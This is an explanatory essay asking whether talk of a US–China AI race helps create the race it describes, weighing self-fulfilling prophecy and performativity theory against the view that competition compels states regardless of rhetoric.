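# Does talk of an AI race help to cause one? Self-fulfilling race narratives and the handing of control to AI

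## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI race narrative is the claim that states or firms are in a contest to build advanced AI, that someone will win it, and that nobody can risk dropping out. American politicians and executives tell it mostly about the United States and China, and take it as a reason to spend more, regulate less and move faster. Many scholars in science and technology studies (the field that studies how societies and their technologies shape one another) reply that the narrative helps to produce the contest it describes. Others think that rivalry leaves states and firms no real choice, because competitors overtake whoever holds back, and that people who speak of a race are merely reporting one. This position is called competitive compulsion.

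The AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", is a good example of the narrative. It opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in" AI, then states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits. President Trump expressed the same idea on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the ChinaTechNews report *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before.

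The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that officials who treat AI development as a race may create the threat they think they are answering. Each country's extra investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson add that, under this pressure, people will hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster, and will hand over more than they can properly oversee.

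### The charge in five links

The charge breaks down into a chain:

1. Assertion: someone with an audience claims that there is a race.
2. Belief: other people, above all people with budgets and legal powers, accept the claim.
3. Action: because they accept it, they spend, deregulate or hurry.
4. Response: rivals see this and do likewise.
5. Handover: the pressure is now real, and to keep up people give AI systems decisions they would otherwise have kept, or give up the power to check them.

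Each link can fail even if the others hold. The audience may not believe the claim. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. People may also believe the claim without it changing what they do. For example, a senator who already dislikes regulation may cite China to defend a vote they would have cast anyway.

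Rivals may not be listening to talk of a race, or may be reacting to something else, such as American limits on the chips they can buy, which would annoy them whether or not anyone called the competition a race. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai, just as the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. So the line reached China and was unwelcome to at least one person there, but the remark doesn't show that anyone in Beijing spent more because of it.

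A race also need not lead states to hand control to AI, since two states could compete hard and still keep officers in charge of every weapon. Arbel and Tokson point to the drones that both sides in the war in Ukraine use to find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The pressure there comes from the war, so the drones are evidence that pressure leads people to delegate, but not that talk can create the pressure. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, comes closer to connecting race talk with delegation when he declares that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

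The chain can also start in the middle, with states hurrying. If they were already doing so before anyone called it a race, then talk of a race and belief in one didn't cause the hurry, and those who think competition forces states to hurry are right about where the pressure comes from.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The central idea comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with a story about an invented bank. One Wednesday in 1932, factory workers queue to withdraw their money because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The bank is sound, but no bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each of them tries to get there before the others. By the end of Thursday, the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

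Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false view come true. This happens between states, though not in astronomy, where a prediction about Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton's own example is close to the charge made against the AI race narrative. People on both sides decide that war between two nations is inevitable. Their representatives grow estranged and answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles rise, and the expectation of war helps to bring it on. Merton also saw that such beliefs last because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

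The sociologist Biggs later made the idea testable in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). He requires a causal sequence, which for AI would be that American officials believe China is racing, they fund AI and deregulate it as a result, and this causes China to race. At least some of the people involved must also misread the sequence and think the belief simply reflected what China was doing anyway. To tell whether the belief caused the race or only reflected it, one asks whether the outcome would change if the belief alone were different.

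Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they thought them less intelligent, and so produced the poor results that seemed to prove it. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalization of hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would have done little to improve black Americans' education, and Biggs's definition is strict enough to exclude the case. The same doubt applies to any lobbyist who cites China when asking for lighter regulation, because the lobbyist might want lighter regulation anyway.

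Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is looser than Merton's in one way and stricter in another. It is looser because the original belief need not be false, only arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have made a different reality. This helps with AI, where it may be impossible to settle whether China "was racing" in a given year. It is stricter because the people involved must not realise that their expectations produce the outcome. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, and they know this is the reason, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a prophecy. By that standard, officials who understand that their programme will spur Beijing on, and who go ahead because they expect Beijing to move regardless, are in a security dilemma rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

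When sensible people act on a doubtful belief, it is often because wrongly ignoring it would do them far more harm than wrongly acting on it. A bank depositor can be rational to withdraw even when the rumour is probably false, because a needless withdrawal wastes only an afternoon, while wrongly staying put loses everything. People who urge their country to race reason about coming second in much the same way. Their reasoning depends on the assumption that racing needlessly would do little harm. Arbel and Tokson reject that assumption because they think a careless race could end in war or human extinction.

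Merton's bank is also a weaker example than its fame suggests. Biggs reviews the statistical work on American banks before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, runs seem to have forced fundamentally sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his tale, found that the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. Large depositors had better information and kept their confidence. Many people can therefore act on a false belief without making it true, if enough well-informed people don't act on it.

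### Performative statements

Scholars of science and technology more often use the word performativity, meaning the capacity of a statement or theory to change the thing it describes. They took it from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out in the 1950s that some utterances do something rather than report something. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, and someone who says "I bet you sixpence" has made a bet. Such utterances are neither true nor false, but they can misfire, as when one of the couple is already married.

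The sociologist Michel Callon applied the word "performative" to economics in 1998. MacKenzie (2006) explained in *Is Economics Performative?* that to call economics performative is to argue that it does things as well as describing an economy outside itself. His favourite case is the Black–Scholes model, a formula published in 1973 for pricing options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price). On the day the Chicago options exchange opened in April 1973, call options there cost 30 to 40 per cent more than the model implied. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, recounts that one trader rang Myron Scholes to tell him his model was a joke. Scholes persuaded him that the model was right and the options were overpriced, and the trader went to ask for more money so that he could sell them. Traders went on to use the model widely, and economists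 eventually found that actual prices matched it closely.

MacKenzie distinguishes several levels of performativity. The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race can illustrate them all. Performativity is generic when people in the field merely use a claim. Senator Ted Cruz used this one in May 2025, when he announced a hearing and said that the way to beat China in the AI race was to outrace it in innovation. Performativity is effective when the use makes a difference, as it would if Congress dropped a safety rule that it would have kept without the claim. MacKenzie calls it Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when the use makes the world more like the claim, as it would if Chinese agencies saw the rule dropped and sped up their own work, so that there was more of a race than before. The charge against the race narrative requires Barnesian performativity, but quotations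 from speeches establish only the generic kind.

Acting on a claim can also make it less true. MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity, and Merton had already named the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. MacKenzie and Bamford find three ways this happens in finance. First, before the crash of October 1987, investors who used option theory to protect themselves traded shares in a way that disrupted the calm price movements the theory assumed. Second, before the banking crisis of 2007–08, bankers gamed models that were used to regulate them. Third, people have deliberately adopted models of wildly unstable markets to make such markets less likely.

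Something similar may happen in AI. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up often causes followers to speed up too. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and kept quiet about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. If this is the usual pattern, people who act on the race narrative make it truer that everyone is racing but less likely that anyone will win. The deliberate route also has a counterpart in AI. AI-risk writers, who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or take power from humanity, often describe a race in the hope of stopping it.

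Most statements change nothing. In *The modes of performativity*, a review of a literature of more than 6,700 works, Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025) write that a statement takes effect only if it is credible and carries authority, its proponents have standing, and the people it concerns are receptive. A president's statement to agencies that want larger budgets meets all of these conditions.

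### Causing a fact and constituting one

In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013) argues that sociologists should stop using Austin's term "performative" for the effects of economic theories on markets. Saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, and nothing further has to happen. But publishing a pricing formula doesn't itself create a market, because people have to read, learn, trust and trade on the formula, and prices move afterwards as an effect. MacKenzie has since accepted the point, writing with Bamford that they are dealing with causes and effects, not with acts that consist in words.

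Ortmann's forthcoming *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* takes a middle position. Mäki's reading is too narrow, because Austin also included the effects people bring about by speaking, such as alarming a listener. But the effects of interest here are only those Ortmann calls reflexive, in which the circulation of a claim changes the thing it refers to in a way that bears on whether the claim is true. He uses Merton's example of a bank. An official with the right powers can make a bank insolvent by declaring it so, whereas an economist who calls it unstable can at most start a run.

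Everyone who talks about an AI race is in the economist's position, because no one can make China race by declaring that it does. The White House can make dominance the national goal by announcing it, but that is at most half of a race, since someone else has to compete too. The claim that race talk helps to cause a race is therefore a causal one, and it depends on ordinary evidence about who believed what, who did what as a result, and what would have happened otherwise.

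Ortmann adds that one has to know what a claim refers to before asking whether the claim changed it. The race narrative refers to both the rivals' conduct and the prize they are competing for. Talk can plausibly change the conduct, but it has far less influence on whether the leader in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. If no such advantage is available, competing for it will not create one.

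### Shared futures and the direction of influence

A race needs a goal, and two bodies of work deal with where such goals come from. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term sociotechnical imaginary in 2009 for the way national technology projects express an idea of the nation. According to Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne in *Shaping the future*, Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to deliver. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, described victory as a future in which the world runs on American technology. That vision fits this definition better than a founder's private one would, because ministries and budgets support it.

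The sociology of expectations focuses more on how hopeful statements come to create obligations. Harro van Lente studied this in the 1990s, and Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed the field in 2006. In their account, promises turn into requirements. Engineers promise that a technology will do something remarkable, sponsors set money aside, and the promise goes into plans and specifications. The engineers then have to deliver, and competitors who never promised anything have to explain why they aren't working on the technology. This can happen without anyone being mistaken or dishonest, so the idea is wider than Merton's. A firm may sincerely tell a government that AGI is close and will settle who dominates the century, and others will still have to respond to the programme that follows.

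An old dispute about whether technology drives society lies behind these ideas. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its best-known statement is Marx's line that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Constructivists hold that people make technologies, interests and rivalries through social choices and shared beliefs, and could have made them differently. Historians who study the origins of technologies closely mostly agree with the constructivists, according to the summary of Smith (1994) in *Does Technology Drive History?*, and conclude that technologies remain open to democratic control. Competitive compulsion is a separate thesis from determinism, because one can believe both that AI goes where people push it and that rivalry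 leaves them no choice but to push. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has nonetheless combined the two theses in a defence of determinism. Things that people construct through shared beliefs are still real, as the closure of Millingville's bank was.

### False, exaggerated or self-made

Critics of the race narrative tend to mix three claims: that there is no race, that the race is smaller or matters less than people say, and that the race is real because people believed in it. At the end of its article, Transformer calls the story of the race "overstated", then calls the part about decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", then says the story may be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Arbel and Tokson deny in their title that the race is real, then warn that a race sustains itself once begun, and later argue that the race's rewards are modest and temporary.

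One can consistently hold all three only if they apply to different things or different dates. For example, someone could think that the prize is exaggerated, that China was not racing when American officials first said it was, and that it is racing now because they said so. Each part needs its own evidence. Judging the size of the prize requires evidence about markets and weapons, and judging what China is doing today requires people who read Chinese budgets and plans. Showing that belief created the race requires the history of both countries and a defensible guess about what would have happened without the belief.

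The remedies also differ. Accurate reporting about China could dispel belief in a race that does not exist, and a sober estimate of the prize could shrink an exaggerated race. A self-fulfilling race is harder to stop. Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the belief that started it, and he did not expect education campaigns to persuade them. Even a perfectly informed person may have reason to act as if the belief were true. A depositor who learns on Wednesday afternoon that the bank was sound on Tuesday should still join the queue, because the run itself could ruin the bank.

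## The case that race talk creates the pressure it describes

Constructivists base most of their case on close readings of what governments and companies publish about AI. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They selected documents that these governments had officially labelled AI strategies between 2016 and 2020 and that contained some policy measures, then added a 2021 text from the new Biden administration. The fourteen documents were of very different kinds, including China's Next Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the report of a White House summit with industry, and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

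They first read all the documents for themes that recurred across countries. Then they grouped the themes into four building blocks that appear in every country's documents: AI is inevitable, AI is necessary, the future is uncertain, and leaders must step in. Finally, they worked out how the blocks fit together into a story. They were more interested in the structure of the argument than in particular policies or sums of money.

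Some officials describe AI as a break with the past, and others as the next step in a national tradition. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, placed it alongside the American oil that fuelled the world's industries and the American medicine that conquered diseases. Bareis and Katzenbach think both versions present AI as something that happens to people, who can only adapt to it.

Competition then makes adopting AI seem urgent as well as inevitable. The Chinese government wrote in 2017 that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". The American defence department warned in its AI strategy that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete defences, weaker alliances and smaller markets. The German government, which elsewhere promised ethical AI, wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".

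The governments describe a force that nobody can stop, but then say that its effects are still open and that leaders must steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach call this somewhat inconsistent, but they see why it appeals to those leaders: it gives them a reason to act and everyone else a reason to go along.

The four governments differed much more in the futures they wanted. Germany focused on manufacturing and promised self-determination for each citizen. France wanted AI for medicine and clean transport, and Macron warned against technology becoming a means of control. The Trump administration promised to empower the American worker by removing barriers to business. The Chinese government wanted AI to improve living standards and also to monitor the public, detect changes in group psychology and keep society stable.

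These governments were pursuing different goals rather than competing for the same one, which counts against a literal reading of the race narrative. It is also harder to argue that the narrative drives policy when much the same language accompanied four different programmes. Each government may have used the common narrative to justify what it already wanted, in which case a different narrative might have worked as well.

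### The companies' version

Private firms now do much of the storytelling. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival AI companies published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI makes confident predictions throughout *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is about ten times as long and heavily qualified.

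Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

- Each author disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then forecasts the cure of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Each places AGI at the end of a long historical movement, so that its arrival looks like nobody's decision. Altman gets from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences.
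- Each admits that there are risks without letting them change the forecast.
- Each makes companies like the author's own seem indispensable, while leaving out competitors, investors and profits.

Barkett's boldest claim is that this vision reflects the position of the two firms as well as the personalities of the two men. Altman and Amodei are competitors who present themselves very differently, so they had good reason to tell different stories, but Barkett thinks they told the same story in different styles. On this account, a firm that builds a momentous technology under heavy scrutiny and light regulation needs a story that makes its authority look natural, whoever runs it.

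Two essays are weak evidence for such a claim. Barkett grants that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that there is no other firm in quite the same position that might have written differently. Separating the effect of position from that of personality would require such a firm, or evidence that people in other positions tell different stories. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 that also treats technological progress as the only road to prosperity, so people outside the laboratories tell the story too. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown also suggests that a chief executive in this position has some freedom in what to say, although someone can ask for a technology to arrive more slowly and still think it inevitable.

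Both essays are relevant to the race narrative's claim that nobody can drop out, though neither is mainly about beating China. If AGI is simply the next stage of history, a company or country that stops developing it will not prevent it and will only be absent when it arrives.

### Options that drop out of sight

A story can lead people to stop considering an option that no one has argued against. Barkett sees this in both essays, which hardly mention slower development or development led by other institutions. The same thing can happen in a ministry. Officials who take the spread of AI for granted will discuss how fast to adopt it and who should supply it, but seldom whether a welfare office needs it at all.

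In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for this narrowing in one text from each of three camps that agree on little. The first text came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could wipe out humanity. The second was Andreessen's manifesto, which represented accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. The third was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represented critics who care most about present harms such as surveillance and biased systems. They conclude that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy. MIRI wants international control with an "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants power to pass to marginalised communities.

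This is a loose sense of determinism. A doctor who warns that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and MIRI's warning has the same form. DAIR's staff insist that people may refuse to build a technology, an option a determinist would overlook. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger point when they complain that each camp offers only one way out. They favour gradual regulation that officials test and revise as evidence comes in, and none of the three texts leaves much room for it.

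McInerney, in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, traces some of the narrowing to racial thinking. American talk of an AI arms race revives the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which East and West are separate and opposed cultures. It also revives the Yellow Peril, the old fear among Europeans and Americans that China would overrun or control them. If the two countries are opponents by nature, neither could choose to cooperate. As a blunt example of the rhetoric, Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

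French, German and Chinese officials also wrote about fierce competition in AI, and Bareis and Katzenbach do not report that these officials drew on fears of Asia. Racial imagery is therefore unlikely to be the source of talk of an AI race in general. But it may help explain why Americans so often single out China as the opponent, and why some of them rule out cooperating with it.

The most substantial evidence on whether race talk closes off cooperation comes from a group at Cambridge University that opposes the race narrative. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by academics, diplomats and former officials. One essay, Turobov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, among them the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. Turobov's team found these bodies converging on the same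 priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, rather than splitting into American and Chinese camps as the race narrative had led the team to expect. The bodies differ in how they pursue these priorities. For example, the ASEAN countries of South-East Asia emphasise telling citizens when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.

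Turobov thinks the bodies reached similar priorities independently because they faced similar problems. But he also writes that the G20 endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and that national strategies now refer to them, which sounds more like copying. Agreeing on principles also requires little. Two countries can sign the same declaration on transparency while their leading laboratories compete as hard as before. Still, there was a great deal of cooperation on paper even after years of loud race talk, which counts against the strong version of the foreclosure argument. Turobov's complaint that Western policymakers who think only about China fail to notice this cooperation is narrower and easier to defend.

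### Caution as disloyalty

The race narrative also changes what it means to urge caution. Someone who proposes a safety test is normally proposing a trade-off, but under the race narrative the same person is helping the other side. In an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, Andreessen called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". If he is right, most safety rules increase the danger they are meant to reduce, because they slow down the United States. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

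People can make this kind of argument without citing a foreign rival. In his manifesto, Andreessen argues that any slowing of AI causes preventable deaths and is therefore "a form of murder". Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he associates critics with Luddites and communists. With China as a rival, officials can present this hostility to caution as patriotism. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which committed the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership". Oldenburg and Papyshev read the order as treating regulation mainly as a possible hindrance to American supremacy.

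Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer at Howard University who contributed to the Cambridge collection, expects a race to the bottom in which speed takes priority over people's rights. But none of these writers identifies an official who wanted a safeguard and dropped it for fear of seeming unpatriotic. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese conference participant who said that America's Action Plan had made it harder to argue for guardrails in China. Such evidence would be hard to find, since people who keep quiet leave few records.

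### A prize with no finish line

In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (2026), Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and was the first global head of policy at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argues that the metaphor causes harm by changing how leaders behave. Leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, she says, and because nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Without a known finish line, a government cannot tell when it has done enough.

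Harding also thinks that there is no finish line. This could work against haste, because if nobody can win for good, a government that fell behind could still catch up. The pressure she describes therefore depends on leaders believing that there is a finish line without knowing where it is. Some leaders plainly believe there is one. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Action Plan's demand that America win this race "just like we won the space race".

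Harding also uses the space race, but as an example of how rivals can agree on rules through diplomacy. The same episode can support both a call to win and a call to negotiate, which suggests that the race metaphor limits people's choices less than its critics sometimes claim.

*Lawfare* accepts that American superiority in AI has some value at the margin. It objects that the race framing turns this marginal benefit into something America must have no matter what, so officials skip the cost-benefit analysis they apply to every other technology. In *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle offers an explanation of why winning looks so valuable. The leading AI companies, most of them American or Chinese, are fighting over market share, where one firm's gain is largely another's loss, and observers project this struggle onto the countries. But AI, like electricity,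 has uses throughout the economy, and one country's use of electricity did not deprive others of it.

Coyle's comparison fits economic growth better than war, and she concedes that AI certainly has military applications. A better metaphor also would not end the rivalry between companies. If that rivalry is close to zero-sum, the pressure on a chief executive comes from competitors who would take the company's customers.

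*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests why the prize can stay large for so long. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some unspecified time, so it is very hard to discredit, whereas hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Supporters can call AGI close when they want investment and distant when someone asks for results. They can also present it as both a cure for disease and a threat to humanity, and either description makes it sound too important to leave to someone else.

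Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as technically infeasible, and AI progress since then has made that part of the argument look dated. Some of the promises were less vague than the theory requires. For example, Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which people can check. A large prize may also be real, because the theory doesn't show that evidence for the prize is missing, only how belief in it could survive without evidence.

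### Money that has to earn a return

Words become harder to take back once someone has spent money on them, which Bareis and Katzenbach call lock-in. A strategy brings funding, rules and new organisations, and a government that has told voters and companies what to expect from them risks its reputation if it turns back. Bareis and Katzenbach write only that lock-in might happen "down the road", and that the path from talk to technology is "anything but a linear progression", because lawsuits, public resistance or the fall of a government can interrupt it.

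The pressure to deliver is more direct in private finance. Venture capitalists fund companies that have no immediate profits, on the chance that a few will grow enormously. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this encourages founders to make large promises, since modest ones cannot justify the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Its agreement with Microsoft had reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Investors who pay such prices need the founders' promises to come true, so they have reason to keep repeating them.

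Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump endorsed, connects this money to the race between countries, since its backers could point to the need to stay ahead. The data centres and power stations will remain after the race talk ends, and their owners will look for ways to use them.

Lock-in better explains why an investment persists than why people made it. A government that had built the same data centres for medical research would face the same pressure to use them. Investors also had other reasons to invest. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that the success of ChatGPT, along with research showing that larger models performed better, made the promises more believable. Investors presumably noticed that hundreds of millions of people chose to use ChatGPT.

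### A reason for rivals to respond

Talk can create a race only if it reaches the other side and changes what that side does. Verity Harding makes this part of the case most directly. In BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she warns that the trouble with the arms race narrative is that "we're making it true by using the analogy".

A passage in China's 2017 plan fits this argument. Chinese officials justified the plan partly by observing that the major developed countries were making AI a leading strategy to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security. But the plan predates every American document in Bareis and Katzenbach's sample, so none of those texts can have provoked it. The passage also refers to what other countries were doing, and a government might react to foreign programmes in the same way even if their sponsors never used the word "race".

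States may also talk about military AI to confuse or deter one another. Bareis (2025), in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, extends the study of national strategies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva but cannot agree on whether any exist yet. In 2018 Germany proposed to count a weapon as autonomous only if it could learn and develop self-awareness, a test that no weapon then met. Bareis asks whether states deliberately use such visions to confuse or deter. If they do, bold talk about military AI might sometimes be meant to discourage a rival from competing, but it could still alarm that rival.

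The Cambridge contributors do not all think that talk is the main cause. According to a summary by the Bennett School of Public Policy, which houses the project, Harding regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable but objects to the arms race framing because it encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real threats do. A government in that position may care more about its own voters, generals and manufacturers than about what its rival says. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns from Japan's experience that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology, and that gives them a reason to compete harder.

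### What close reading can and cannot show

These studies establish that governments with very different politics described AI in strikingly similar terms, and that the heads of competing firms made similar promises. Seeing these similarities requires comparing several strategies or essays. Close reading also helps readers notice what a text leaves out, such as its writer's commercial interests.

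The similarity may partly reflect how Bareis and Katzenbach chose what to compare. They drew their four building blocks from the same documents in which they then found them, and picked themes that all four countries shared. According to the dissertation, Bareis carried out the analysis, and the article mentions no second reader who sorted the passages independently. The sample also includes only governments that had already decided to have an AI strategy. We would learn more about what talk of competition adds by studying governments that saw no need for a strategy, or that invested in AI without such talk.

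A larger gap in the evidence is whether race talk affects spending. Barkett says that the method cannot show whether anyone was persuaded. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or some other way, and suggest interviewing the people involved. So none of these researchers claims to have shown that race talk changed budgets, although readers can easily come away thinking that they have.

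Constructivists reply that a national strategy is itself a form of action. Bareis and Katzenbach describe these documents as a hybrid of policy and discourse, in which the same text that tells the story also allocates money and sets rules, and budgets and institutions follow. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the strategies as empty words, but it doesn't show which words mattered. A document that assigns money to laboratories will lead to spending on laboratories, whatever officials write about China in its introduction. An official may also have secured the money before writing the introduction. In that case, the race narrative explains neither the budget nor the document, even though the budget came after the document.

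Sceptics assume that companies have fixed interests, such as raising money and avoiding regulation, and choose whatever story serves them. Barkett's deeper reply is that the story also helps to create those interests. On this view, a chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation helps to create the role of humanity's technological steward, and then acquires the interests that go with it. This may well be true, but it makes the argument harder to test, because there is no longer a fixed interest against which to measure the story's effect. One could still check whether people who move into a similar job at a firm with a different public story come to want different things over time, as they should if Barkett is right.

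American policy shows why the comparison needs care. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the Biden administration continued its predecessor's talk of technological leadership. Yet in 2023 President Biden signed an order that applied regulation to models trained with very large amounts of computation, which Trump's 2025 order set out to replace with a lighter approach. Talk of leadership was therefore compatible with both more regulation and less. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply, in effect, that the rhetoric also changed, becoming more nationalist in 2025. But the party in power changed at the same time, and a new president who disliked regulation could account for both the change in rhetoric and the lighter rules.

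A causal test would have to vary only the belief in a race, as Biggs asks. Researchers could look in minutes, drafts and interviews for signs that this belief changed officials' minds before they decided to spend. They could compare governments that have similar resources and access to the technology but talk about it differently. They could also give officials the same proposal with and without a passage about China and see whether support differs, although approving a proposal in an experiment is easier than finding the money for it. Breakthroughs such as ChatGPT prompt both race talk and investment, so the best cases would be those in which the talk changed for an unrelated reason while the technology stayed the same.

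Testing how China responds to American race talk would be harder still, because American officials often talk of a race, spend money and restrict exports at around the same time. Researchers would want to find occasions when officials talked of a race without taking such measures, or the reverse, and then look for a change in Chinese plans.

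## The case that competition compels whatever anyone says

Governments may have described AI in similar terms because they were under similar pressure. If so, it hardly matters whether officials believe in a race or talk about one. A country that neglects a powerful technology will eventually have to deal with a country that didn't, and will then either adopt the technology or lose ground.

### Dafoe's reply to the constructivists

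The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, which he addressed to the field of science and technology studies. He had started a doctorate in one of the field's leading departments, at Cornell, because he wanted to explain long-run patterns in history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he recalled the department telling him that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious defended it. Dafoe later became the first director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by the time of the interview he ran frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He made the argument before he joined DeepMind, which is one of the competitors.

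Dafoe calls his theory military–economic adaptationism. He says that technology only opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He agrees with constructivists that groups use technology in different ways for reasons of taste, politics and belief. But every group needs resources to keep going, and most groups have neighbours. If one group finds a use that makes it richer or stronger, the others eventually come under pressure to copy it, because they lose resources to that group if they don't. Over the centuries, the surviving societies come to rely on whatever competes well, including things their members never wanted.

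Constructivists can then be right about single cases and determinists about the long run. Someone who studies how people designed the bicycle will find them arguing, changing their minds and choosing, while someone who compares civilisations over a thousand years will find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe imagines a science of waves in which some researchers study wind and others throw rocks into the water. They would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead, even if nobody could yet explain why. The tides stand for history's long-run trends, which Dafoe explains by competition.

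His main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa rulers wanted to preserve the samurai way of life, so they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan kept this policy for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

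The story shows that outsiders can end a society's choice, but also that the choice can last for two centuries. That is far longer than anyone making AI policy needs, although Japan had the sea to protect it. Japan also survived the outsiders' arrival. Its leaders saw the ships, argued about what to do, and changed course.

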